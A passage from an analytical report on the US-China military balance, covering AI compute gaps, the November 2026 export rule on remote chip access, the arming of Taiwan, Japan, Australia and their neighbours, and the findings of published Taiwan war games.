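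The estimates are mostly consistent with one another. The last three measure the gap between open and closed models, which is close to the gap between the two countries only because Chinese companies currently make the best open-weight models. They also leave out anything that companies in either country have not released.

All of these gaps are small for such a large difference in compute. According to Heffernan, IFP calculated that a 16-fold lead in training compute would normally put American models about 13 months ahead. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so this would fit a field in which extra chips and better algorithms together double the best models' effective compute about every three months.

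IFP attributes the rest of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. China has rejected American accusations that its companies do this aggressively. American companies have begun to block the practice, and if they succeed, the gap could widen without any change in computing power.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The United States uses export controls to protect its lead in chips. An October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in June 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

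The controls appeared to leave a gap, because a Chinese laboratory that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them over the internet from someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

Since 19 November 2026 a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. ChinaTalk puts this limit at about 760 H100s. The rule would not apply if a Chinese laboratory rented 500 H100s in one data centre in Japan. It would apply if the laboratory rented 400 in each of two data centres there that share their work, because the combined total would be 800.

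The rule also covers laboratories that rent through a middleman and chips that are already in place, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing operators have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, almost all shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Buyers based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

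The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts chips that only run recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The operator of the two largest Malaysian sites with Chinese tenants earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of the computing power at those sites could fall outside the rule.

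BIS may also lack the legal authority for the rule. It had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The proposed Remote Access Security Act would expand its powers to cover such services and make the rule easier to defend in court.

That act is one of several proposals for stricter controls. A handful of bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Any not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. A year earlier, John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed that controls keep China's total AI compute below 10 per cent of America's.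 On Epoch AI's figures, Chinese data centres already have about 14 per cent.

In January 2026, however, BIS relaxed its policy on some exports in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a powerful but no longer leading Nvidia chip. When a senator asked about such sales in April, Paparo said he had "deep concerns" about anything that would help China build a better AI-powered headquarters. Few H200s have reached Chinese companies this way, because Beijing has in effect blocked imports to help its own chipmakers.

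### What Chinese laboratories expect

Chinese companies expect the rule to slow them down. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on its own chips.

Both companies are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they are among the first to get the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are in a weaker position. They make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Moonshot and Z.ai also built the models that lead Raschka's and Epoch AI's comparisons, so delays at these two small companies could noticeably widen the measured gap.

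ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay the compute available for training China's most advanced models. Each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would put China a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat less than 60 per cent. The models themselves would probably be delayed less, because laboratories can still use distillation and copy methods that others have found.

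Smuggling would also reduce the effect. IFP estimates that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, nearly as much as rented chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced technology that tracks where its chips are, which should make smuggling harder.

In the longer run, the result depends on Chinese factories. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, but that share could rise even if total supply grew slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of those Nvidia sells. The main obstacle is a shortage of fast memory. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, has begun to make a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable.

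### From an AI lead to military power

Paparo sees compute as central to decision superiority, and told the Senate that it lets a force "think better and faster". More chips let a headquarters do more analysis at once. If software on one chip can search 100 satellite images an hour, ten chips would take ten hours to search 10,000 images, and a hundred chips would take one hour. That difference matters a lot when the target is a moving ship.

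A hundred chips are a tiny part of either country's supply. For this kind of work, the PLA needs suitable chips at the headquarters that will use them, so a national total in the millions is almost irrelevant. The total matters more for training the best models and for running thousands of agents at once, for example to search an opponent's software for weaknesses.

An AI lead is therefore most likely to matter in cyber operations. In the British institute's simulated network attack, the best closed models came close to completing all 32 steps, while the open-weight models fell well short. A government that is months ahead in AI may find and exploit a flaw in an opponent's network before the opponent can repair it.

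In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave the best-known reasons for doubting that such a lead would last. He describes AI as a general-purpose technology, more like the combustion engine than a weapon. Engines changed war as they were built into tanks, trucks and aircraft and armies learned to use them. Horowitz expects technologies developed by commercial companies to spread quickly, which shortens the inventor's advantage. He argues that the greater benefit then goes to armed forces that can change their organisation and training.

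Slow adoption can cancel a lead in AI models. Suppose an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese company matches it in July. If the Pentagon takes 18 months to approve the American model and train its staff to use it, its staff can start using it in July of the following year. If the PLA needs only nine months, its units can use the equally good Chinese model in April of that year, three months earlier.

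Recent experience supports Horowitz on data and organisation. A more capable model in Maven would not by itself have corrected the old database entry behind the strike on the school in Minab, and the PLA's services still have trouble sharing data. Paparo called adoption the most important part of keeping the lead.

There is good evidence that capable models spread quickly. PLA units have asked suppliers for tools based on DeepSeek's downloadable models, and chip controls cannot recall a model that is already online. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out the attacks. It failed against Chrome, but a few months earlier this kind of attack would have required a skilled person or a leading closed model.

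Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scores far lower. A ship or a field headquarters would probably have to use a weaker model or depend on a data-centre link that an enemy could jam.

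This is a smaller obstacle for the PLA as a whole. One per cent of IFP's estimate for China is 46,000 H100 equivalents. If each counted as one of the 64 chips needed to run a copy of Kimi K3, that would be enough for about 700 copies, each of which could serve many people.

The software that guides a small attack drone has to run on a cheap chip, because a single Nvidia H100 costs many times as much as the drone. Training that software takes more computing power, but far less than training a leading language model. Export controls on advanced chips will therefore do little to limit China's small drones.

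The November rule will probably affect the PLA slowly and indirectly. The PLA is unlikely to put secret data on rented chips in Malaysia, so the rule has little effect on it today. But if the rule delays the next Moonshot or DeepSeek model by six months, the PLA will also get that model later.

Epoch AI has found that AI models have improved faster since late 2024, when companies began to train them to reason through problems step by step. If progress keeps accelerating, a six-month lead will represent a larger difference in ability each year, and armed forces that are slow to adopt new models will lose more by waiting.

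## How Taiwan, Japan, Australia and other neighbours are arming

China's neighbours are also buying missiles, drones and ships. Taiwan and Japan mainly cite the threat from China, South Korea cites North Korea, and India has to consider both China and Pakistan. Several governments also doubt that the United States would protect them, or want work for their own factories. Governments can leave out some of their reasons, but the dates of their decisions help to test the explanations they give.

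### Taiwan's divided defence budget

In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion) over eight years. A special budget is separate from the annual one and lets a government commit money for several years at once. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party holds only 51 of the legislature's 113 seats. The two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party, hold 60. They blocked the proposal nine times, according to Kessler's *Can Taiwan Build Drones?*. The legislature then approved much of the plan in pieces.

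| Date in 2026 | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Special act for American weapons until 2033 | up to NT$780 billion |
| 29 May | First yearly instalment under that act | NT$8.8 billion |
| 14 August | Regular budget for 2026 | NT$63.4 billion for drones |
| 27 August | Six-year law for Taiwanese uncrewed systems | up to NT$240 billion |
| 20 November | Supplementary budget for 2026 | NT$145.7 billion for defence |

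The amounts should not be added together, because some are ceilings and others are money the armed forces can spend. The first instalment of the May act was only about 1 per cent of its ceiling. *Legislature okays NT$8.8bn arms fund* (Fang, 2026) reported that the act left out Taiwanese-made drones and parts of T-Dome, a planned air defence network.

Lai wanted a NT$210 billion special budget for the drones. The August law offered more money in total but capped it at NT$40 billion a year, and lawmakers must approve each year's share, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Taiwan’s Parliament Finally Passes Drone Bill to Back Hedgehog Strategy*. That could cause long delays. The regular 2026 budget did not pass until mid-August that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026).

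The cabinet therefore put 13 projects that had failed in May into the supplementary budget. They include surveillance drones, attack drones and uncrewed boats, budgeted at NT$55.9 billion, according to 愛傳媒's *政院通過115年度追加預算 國防編1457億強化戰力 無人機、彈藥補充成重點* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *追加預算三讀6,076億元一毛未刪 行政院：卓榮泰表達感謝* reported that the legislature passed the budget uncut. The defence ministry wants its drone units to have a basic stock by the end of 2027. It also plans to raise ammunition reserves from about 30 days' supply to 120.

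Taiwan's defence funds can remain frozen even after they are approved. In October, more than 150 requests to release funds were waiting for a legislative committee to review them, according to UA.News' *More than 150 requests to unfreeze defense funds remain unreviewed in Taiwan*.

The KMT says special budgets escape proper oversight and invite corruption. Kessler thinks the party also wants to embarrass the government. The KMT's leader, Cheng Li-wun, favours more dialogue with Beijing. Lai has promised that his original plan would create 90,000 jobs. Taiwan is arming because of Chinese pressure, but how fast it does so and which suppliers it chooses depend largely on domestic politics.

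### Taiwan's drone production

Taiwan wants about 200,000 attack drones, 1,400 surveillance drones and 1,320 explosive boats, according to Eurasia Review's *Taiwan To Acquire, Develop Drones To Strengthen Defense, Boost Exports*. Its factories, which make drones mostly for other countries, produced roughly 10,000 in 2024 and more than 120,000 in 2025, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Drone Industry Take Off* (2026).

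Taiwan exported 3,472 drones in 2024, 122,726 in 2025 and 191,373 in the first half of 2026, according to a report by DSET, a government-funded research institute, described in Taipei Times' *As drone exports surge, stable foreign demand remains elusive* (2026). Most go to Ukraine through Poland and the Czech Republic (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan gains role in Ukraine drone supply chain*), so orders could fall sharply when the war there ends.

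An official of Taiwan's economics ministry, quoted by Focus Taiwan, nevertheless said that exports made up just over 20 per cent of the industry. He was probably measuring value. The industry's output was worth $408 million in 2025, and the Stimson Center puts that year's exports at $93 million, or 23 per cent. The average exported drone cost about $760. Taiwan sells large numbers of cheap drones abroad, while its own armed forces buy fewer, more expensive ones.

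The government's earlier target was 180,000 drones a year by 2028, according to Hanacek and Richards in *The Arsenal of Autonomy*. Exports in the first half of 2026 alone exceeded that number. The ministry estimates current capacity at 15,000 a month, less than half the average monthly exports in that period, so the estimate must be out of date or exclude some types of drone. The ministry expects more than 100,000 a month by 2030.

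Taiwan's military has only about 5,000 drones, according to an estimate by Resilience Media that SoylentNews reposted. At the export rate of early 2026, Taiwanese factories could build 200,000 small drones in just over six months. But the military needs models that can find ships and resist jamming, and Taiwan still imports much of the software and many of the chips they require.

### Chinese parts in Taiwanese drones

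Taiwan wants a "non-red" supply chain, one without Chinese parts. DSET found that Taiwan still gets most of its battery cells and rare-earth magnets, which drone motors need, from China. It also buys flight-control, communications and positioning chips abroad. The government has approved NT$326 million for seven projects to replace imported chips and software with Taiwanese versions, but some of these will probably take two to three years to reach mass production.

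Some suppliers have apparently hidden Chinese parts. In November prosecutors charged the head of a technology company and his wife with fraud and forgery over training drones for the military. The company's certificates described the drones as entirely Taiwanese, but inspectors found Chinese chips and parts marked "CHINA", according to ABC Color's *Taiwán acusa a dos empresarios locales de suministrar drones militares con chips* (2026).

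In October a court detained two executives of another supplier, Jiin Ming, over similar suspicions. Wellington Koo, the defence minister, said the case involved small orders, sometimes of only two or four drones, and that the military had not taken these drones apart for inspection. It will now do so, RTP's *Taiwan detém dois empresários por uso de componentes chineses em drones militares* reported.

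Inspections can keep compromised chips out of finished drones but do not secure the supply of batteries. Beijing could stop selling battery cells and magnets before a war, and a blockade could keep out replacements from elsewhere. DSET therefore recommends stockpiles and joint purchasing with allies. Taiwan's peacetime drone output does not reliably indicate how many drones it could produce in the second month of a blockade.

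### Taiwan's anti-ship missiles

Taiwan will have more than 1,800 anti-ship missiles by early 2029, according to a Reuters calculation in The Straits Times' *Taiwan beefs up anti-ship missile arsenal to counter threat of Chinese invasion*. Most are American Harpoons and Taiwanese Hsiung Feng missiles. Fakti's *Taiwan to buy 200 more anti-ship missiles amid Chinas growing naval capabilities* gives a planned total of more than 1,400, perhaps because it leaves out some missiles that aircraft and ships carry.

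Taiwan's order for another 200 Hsiung Feng missiles is unusually clear evidence of one side arming in response to the other. The military decided that its original plan was too small because China's navy had grown so quickly, according to Taiwanese press reports cited by Fakti. The missiles will cost NT$22 billion, or about $3.5 million each, and production will take eight years.

Sinking a ship may take two to four hits. Suppose Taiwan has 1,800 missiles, loses half before it can fire them, and Chinese defences and decoys stop 80 per cent of the rest. The remaining 180 hits would sink 60 ships at three hits each. If Taiwan saved three-quarters of its missiles instead of half, it would sink 90. Hiding launchers could therefore be as effective as buying 900 more missiles. Ou Si-fu, of Taiwan's main military think tank, says the aim is to prevent a landing, which does not require sinking the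 whole fleet.

The crews also have to find the ships. Taiwan's navy plans to buy 280 American V-BAT reconnaissance drones, 212 of them for its coastal command and missile units. The drones are meant to help these units keep fighting if Chinese attacks disrupt the command structure, according to UA.News' *Taiwan to buy 292 V-BAT reconnaissance drones from Shield AI*.

Kessler also cites growing doubt in Taiwan about whether the United States would arm and defend it. President Trump added to that doubt in May, when he said he would decide on an arms package worth up to $14 billion after talking to Xi Jinping. Even so, Taiwan is not preparing to fight alone, and analysts at RAND, CSIS and elsewhere argue that it could not defeat an invasion or blockade without American help.

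### Japan's budget and its reasons for arming

Japan's government has met much less resistance in parliament. In December 2022 it announced a plan to spend ¥43 trillion on defence over five years and to raise defence-related spending to 2 per cent of national output, after decades at around 1 per cent. The defence budget for fiscal year 2026, which began in April, is a record of about ¥9 trillion ($58 billion), almost 4 per cent more than the initial 2025 budget. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi used a supplementary budget to reach the 2 per cent target two years early.

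The 2022 strategy described China as Japan's greatest strategic challenge. Events that year gave the government reasons to act. Russia invaded Ukraine in February, Chinese missiles fell in waters near Japan's southern islands in August, and North Korea fired a missile over northern Japan in October.

Dates alone cannot separate these causes, but the types of weapons help to distinguish them. Japan is building two large missile-defence ships because of North Korea's missiles, but its long-range anti-ship missiles in the south-west would be much more useful against China's navy than against North Korea.

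American pressure affected the pace. Takaichi announced the faster timetable in October 2025, days before Trump visited Tokyo, when the Trump administration was urging allies to spend more. Higher spending may persuade Washington to stay committed, and would leave Japan better prepared if Washington did not.

### The upgraded Type 12 and Tomahawk

Japan's 2026 budget includes about ¥970 billion for missiles that its forces can fire from beyond the reach of most enemy weapons. The main Japanese design is an upgraded Type 12, a truck-launched anti-ship missile. The upgrade raises its range from about 200 km to about 1,000 km.

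In March 2026 Japan's army deployed the first upgraded missiles at Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, a year earlier than planned. Shanghai is about 900 km from Kumamoto, but Taipei is more than 1,200 km away. To cover the Taiwan Strait, the army would have to move launchers to Okinawa or other islands further south.

Japan has also ordered up to 400 American Tomahawks for its destroyers. It chose an older version for some of them so that deliveries could begin a year sooner. Bringing forward both missiles suggests that the government saw the danger as urgent and wasn't just trying to support Japanese manufacturers. But the US Navy's orders to replace Tomahawks fired at Iran could delay Japan's deliveries.

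Like China, Japan can hit ships at this range only if it can track them as they move. It is building its own network of imaging satellites, but for now it depends heavily on American intelligence.

Japan calls strikes on enemy territory "counterstrikes" and says it would carry them out only after an attack had begun. Chinese planners cannot verify that intention from the missiles themselves, so Japan's attempt to deter an attack may worsen the security dilemma.

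### SHIELD

Japan plans to defend its coasts with large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines under its SHIELD programme (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense). The vehicles would look for an approaching force and attack it at several distances from the shore. The government has set aside about ¥100 billion ($640 million) in the 2026 budget and wants the system working by March 2028.

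The idea resembles the American Hellscape plan but is meant to protect Japan's own islands, which stretch for more than 1,000 km between Kyushu and Taiwan. Japan's armed forces are about a tenth below their authorised strength. Uncrewed patrols could cover more of the coast without more sailors, although people would still have to maintain the vehicles and decide when to attack.

SHIELD's budget of $640 million is only about a tenth of what the long-range missiles receive. It would buy about 300,000 small drones at the price the US Marine Corps paid for its own, but only 16 of the US Navy's medium drone ships. SHIELD's eventual size is therefore hard to estimate from its budget until Japan decides what mixture to buy. Japan makes few military drones and will probably import many of the first ones, so it could have the same trouble with suppliers as Taiwan.

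### Japan's arms exports

For decades Japan allowed almost no arms exports. Rules adopted in 2014 permitted some, but generally limited exports of finished equipment to five uses: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. In 2026 the government removed this limit, making it possible to sell warships, missiles and other lethal weapons to countries that have defence-equipment agreements with Japan.

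Japan turned to arms exports largely to help its own industry. Its manufacturers had long sold weapons only to their own government, in small numbers, which made each one expensive. Export orders can spread the cost of a factory over more weapons and keep it ready to expand in a war. Japan also wants its neighbours' coasts to be well defended.

Australia chose an upgraded version of Japan's Mogami-class frigate in August 2025. It wants 11 ships, with Japan building the first three. The sale did not depend on Japan's 2026 rule change, because the older rules allowed it as a joint development project. The new rules should make similar sales easier, but Japanese yards also have to build ships for Japan's own navy, and they will not immediately have more workers to fill extra orders.

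### Australia and AUKUS

Australia's main uncrewed submarine is Ghost Shark, made by the Australian branch of the American company Anduril. In September 2025 the government signed a contract worth A$1.7 billion (about $1.1 billion) for dozens of them over five years. Ghost Shark is meant to gather intelligence and attack at long range. It could watch the straits north of Australia without risking a crew, but it cannot do everything a nuclear-powered submarine can.

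Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, is designed to fly with crewed aircraft. It can carry sensors ahead of them or add weapons to a formation. In a December 2025 test, one destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. The test showed that the aircraft could take part in an attack, but it did not show that a formation could control many of them under Chinese jamming.

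The 2021 AUKUS agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its other part, Pillar II, covers technology such as AI, underwater drones and hypersonic weapons. The three countries have tested shared AI software on drones and worked on common algorithms for sonar data from their P-8 patrol aircraft, so that one country's detections can help another track a submarine. In 2024 the United States eased its export licensing for Australia and Britain, which removed an obstacle to this work.

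Australia's 2023 defence review cited the size of China's build-up and Beijing's lack of openness about its purpose. It is harder to tell when doubts about American help began. Australia signed the Ghost Shark contract while the Pentagon was reviewing AUKUS in 2025, but it had started the programme in 2022. A more likely reason for the programme than such doubts is that the first American submarines will not arrive until the early 2030s.

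### South Korea, North Korea and India

South Korea has the shipbuilding capacity that the United States lacks. In 2025 it pledged $150 billion for American shipbuilding as part of a trade deal, and the South Korean company Hanwha already owned a shipyard in Philadelphia. South Korea is also investing in drones and uncrewed boats, partly because of its low birth rate. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to around 450,000 people in 2025. The government names North Korea as the main threat and as its reason for wanting nuclear-powered submarines, which Trump approved in October 2025. The shipbuilding pledge had more to do with trade and keeping American support than with North Korea.

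In April 2025 North Korea launched its first 5,000-ton destroyer, the Choe Hyon, which is much larger than its earlier surface warships, and fired missiles from it within days. A second destroyer capsized at its launch in May, and workers refloated it within weeks. The ships could spread North Korea's missiles across more locations, but they will be easier to find than launchers hidden on land and would have little protection from enemy aircraft. Pyongyang says it is responding to American and South Korean forces. Kim Jong Un also wants a navy that can operate further from the coast. The new ships give South Korea and Japan another reason to buy missiles that China may also regard as a threat.

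India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 and used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time. India also fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft with Chinese-made fighters and missiles. In the following months India approved more BrahMos missiles, attack drones and long-endurance surveillance drones. Pakistan created a new command for conventional rockets and missiles in August. The fighting is the most likely cause of these decisions because they followed it so closely. India had planned many of its new submarines and warships years earlier with China's navy in mind.

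### Who imports weapons and who builds them

SIPRI's arms transfer data, published in March 2026, show that China's imports of major weapons fell by about 70 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, because its factories now make equipment it used to buy from Russia. India was the world's second-largest importer after Ukraine, with about 8 per cent of the total. About 40 per cent of its imports came from Russia, down from around 70 per cent in the early 2010s. Pakistan got about 80 per cent of its imports from China.

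Japan and Australia were also among the ten largest importers, with the United States as their main supplier. South Korea was among the ten largest exporters, which shows that a threatened ally can build a strong arms industry. But Kessler points out that Taiwan cannot buy some of the foreign technology that South Korea can.

SIPRI counts deliveries and estimates the military value of each weapon, so its figures do not show what a government paid or has on order. Most of the American weapons that Taiwan authorised in May 2026 will appear in the data only when they arrive. SIPRI also leaves out the smallest drones, and a missile built in Japan does not count as an import even if its parts came from abroad. A fall in imports can therefore mean that a country is disarming or, as in China's case, that it has learned to build its own weapons.

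### Whether to count allies on the American side

Including allies could considerably change a comparison of forces. By SIPRI's figures, Japan and Taiwan together spent $80.4 billion on their armed forces in 2025, equal to 24 per cent of what it estimates China spent. Adding Japan's warships alone would reverse China's lead in the CSIS ship count.

Analysts who include allies in the military balance argue that Beijing has to plan for them. China could not safely send all its forces against Taiwan if Japanese missiles covered the East China Sea and Australian submarines watched the straits further south. Allied bases, ports and repair yards could also help American forces even if the host country did no fighting.

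Those who leave allies out point to uncertainty about whether allied governments would join a war over Taiwan. Japanese law allows the country to fight for a partner when an attack threatens Japan's own survival, but the government would have to decide whether such a war met that test. Australia has refused to promise troops in advance. South Korea would have to keep most of its forces at home in case North Korea attacked.

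An ally with 50 ships and a 60 per cent chance of joining a war would contribute 30 ships on average. In an actual war, however, it might send all 50 or none, or it might open its bases while keeping its fleet at home. A useful comparison would calculate these cases separately instead of relying on the average. It would also account for the possibility that Russia or North Korea might help China, if only by keeping American and allied forces occupied elsewhere.

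American planners have good reason not to count allies who might stay out of a war, but Chinese planners have equally good reason to count them. Each side can therefore look at the same forces and conclude that it is behind and needs more weapons.

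## War games and indices that combine the measures

Analysts have no agreed way to weigh a destroyer against a thousand drones or an ally that might stay out of the war. Those who want a single judgement use war games, which play out a possible conflict, or indices, which combine many indicators into one score. In the best-known published games, China usually fails to take Taiwan if the United States and Japan both fight, but all sides suffer heavy losses. The Lowy Institute's index still ranks the United States above China in Asia, though by the smallest margin yet.

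### How a war game works

War game designers start with a scenario, which sets the year, the countries involved, and each side's forces and their positions. Teams of players, often former officers and officials, then give orders to those forces. Umpires use rules to work out what the orders achieve, and the teams respond in the next turn.

In CSIS's invasion game, for example, each turn covered three and a half days, and most games lasted six to eight turns, or three to four weeks of simulated time, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The designers based some rules on history, using past landings, for instance, to estimate how quickly an army can put troops ashore. They based others on the probability that a weapon destroys its target. If 20 missiles each have a 30 per cent chance of hitting, the average result is six hits, but a dice roll or a computer's random draw can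 produce three or nine.

Running the game again shows how much of the result came from luck or one team's decisions. Changing one assumption, such as whether Japan joins the war, shows how much that assumption matters. Many exercises are run only once. In a tabletop exercise, players usually discuss their decisions once, with few or no combat rules, so the result is better evidence of how leaders might behave than of how many ships would sink.

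### The invasion games of 2023

CSIS ran a war game 24 times, simulating a Chinese landing on Taiwan in 2026, and published the results in January 2023. *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, reports that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most runs but lost tens of thousands of military personnel, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships.

The base scenario used the assumptions the designers thought most likely. They played it three times. China clearly lost two of these games, and the third ended in a stalemate that was turning against it. In the full report (2023), China lost an average of 138 major ships and 155 combat aircraft in this scenario. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and up to 20 other large warships. Chinese missiles destroyed most of the American and Japanese aircraft on the ground.

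Several assumptions could change the outcome:

- **American involvement.** China won when Taiwan fought alone. If Chinese ships can keep landing fresh troops, Taiwan's defenders eventually lose.
- **Bases in Japan.** American fighters could not play an effective part without them.
- **Taiwanese resistance.** Taiwan's army had to contain the Chinese troops who got ashore, since American forces could not arrive in time to do it.
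- **Anti-ship missiles.** The base scenario assumed that JASSM-ER, an American air-launched missile available in large numbers, could hit ships at sea. Public sources left this unclear. Without it, the United States had far fewer missiles to fire at the invasion fleet from a safe distance.

Three runs of the base scenario are too few to estimate China's chance of winning. If that chance were one in three, China would still win none of the three runs about 30 per cent of the time. The full set of 24 runs does not give a probability either, because the designers chose how often to test each set of assumptions.

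### The blockade games of 2025

China might try to cut off Taiwan's supplies instead of landing troops. CSIS's *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), published in July, describes 26 war games of a blockade set in 2028. China's options ranged from having its coast guard board merchant ships to attacking Taiwanese, Japanese and American forces. Taiwan could wait or try to break the blockade, and the amount of outside help varied.

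Energy was Taiwan's main weakness. It imports almost all its fuel, and in the games its natural gas ran out after about ten days and its coal after about seven weeks. Escorted convoys could bring in more, but they would lose ships and lives.

At the higher levels of escalation, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China often lost more, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025). In five "free play" games, teams chose their own moves instead of following a set level of violence. Most players on both sides were reluctant to escalate but did so anyway. A blockade is therefore a poor way for Beijing to avoid a large war, though players may take risks that real leaders would not.

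### Newer games and how they represent AI

Newer exercises include more drones and cyber attacks, but most cover only one part of a war. In November 2025 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, held a two-day game about underwater drones with ranges of more than 1,000 km. AI would let these drones operate submerged without radio signals that could give away their position. They did well at watching Chinese forces before a war, dealing with mines and attacking in groups at narrow passages. They were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait, where the American Hellscape plan would concentrate its drones. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* concludes that underwater drones would be useful only in large numbers and with advance planning, and would not be decisive.

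In July 2026 CSIS held a tabletop exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives responded to simulated Chinese cyber attacks on American infrastructure. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that AI helped the attackers. Another cyber exercise followed in the autumn. Neither was designed to estimate who would win a war. The organisers of the autumn exercise said Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting a war, according to *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

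| Game | Subject | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2023 | Invasion in 2026 | No separate role |
| CSIS, 2025 | Blockade in 2028 | No separate role |
| Atlantic Council, November 2025 | Underwater drones | Lets drones operate without radio contact |
| CSIS, July 2026 | Cyber attacks during a Taiwan crisis | Makes the attacks more capable |

Both Paparo and the PLA most want AI to speed up decisions, but this benefit is difficult to represent in a war game. If a turn lasts three and a half days, a headquarters that finds a target in ten minutes instead of three hours gains nothing unless the designers write a rule for it. They could let that side react in the middle of a turn, or raise its hit rate because its information is fresher. Raising the chance of a hit from 20 to 25 per cent, for example, would give a salvo of 100 missiles 25 hits on average instead of 20. No public test shows whether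 five percentage points is the right bonus, or whether jamming would cancel it.

Extra drones are easier to include because war-game designers can add them to the starting forces. The designers still have to decide how many are close enough to fight and how many get past Chinese defences.

### Munitions spent on Iran

The CSIS invasion game was set in 2026, but its scenario did not include a war with Iran in which the United States had fired thousands of missiles and interceptors. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* describes a debate over how much this matters. According to one article it cites, some administration officials increasingly doubt that the United States could fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan.

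The effect on the game's result would depend on which weapons are missing. With fewer interceptors, more Chinese missiles would reach the bases in Japan, where aircraft losses in the game were already heaviest. Fewer Tomahawks would mean fewer attacks on ports and airfields. But the most important American weapons in the game were long-range anti-ship missiles, and Iran's small navy offered few targets for them. The war has therefore probably increased the losses the United States would suffer in winning, without making an invasion easy. Testing this would require rerunning the game with current stocks, but their exact sizes are secret.

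The war also makes it more realistic to start a war game with a simultaneous crisis elsewhere. *Navigating a Two-Theater Contingency* (Jerzewski 2026) describes a tabletop exercise on that problem by the European Values Center for Security Policy, a Czech institute with an office in Taiwan. The exercise focused on players' decisions and policy lessons and did not calculate battle losses.

### Results that hold across games

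In January 2023, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, held its own war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. China failed to take the island after two weeks and lost 156 warships, including two carriers, and 168 fighters, according to Taipei Times (2023). These losses are close to the averages in the CSIS base scenario. The agreement is encouraging, but both games may have used many of the same public estimates of missile stocks and hit rates, so an error in those estimates could have affected both results.

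Taiwan fared worse in a game run by Taiwanese non-governmental organisations. Nineteen retired admirals and generals from Taiwan, Japan and the United States played out an invasion set in 2030, according to Domino Theory's *War Game Tests Regional Security With U.S. and Japan Involvement*. The team playing Taiwan responded to the first Chinese attacks with a press conference and did not try to retake Pratas, an outlying island. Lee Hsi-min, a retired admiral helping to run the game, made the team replay its last move of the day. By the end, the PLA held the Penghu islands and three areas on Taiwan's east coast, and fighting had spread across the main island, Domino Theory reports. Taiwan's determination to fight was an assumption in the CSIS game, but in this one it depended on the players, who hesitated.

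Heavy losses are the most consistent finding, whichever side wins. A report from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, is sometimes cited alongside these games. It estimates that in a major war the PLA would lose 100,000 people and the United States 5,000 military personnel, according to Younger (2026), in *Taiwan conflict 'catastrophic' for China*. Its contributors wrote China's defeat into the scenario in advance, so the report can help readers consider the consequences of a failed invasion but provides no evidence that an invasion would fail.

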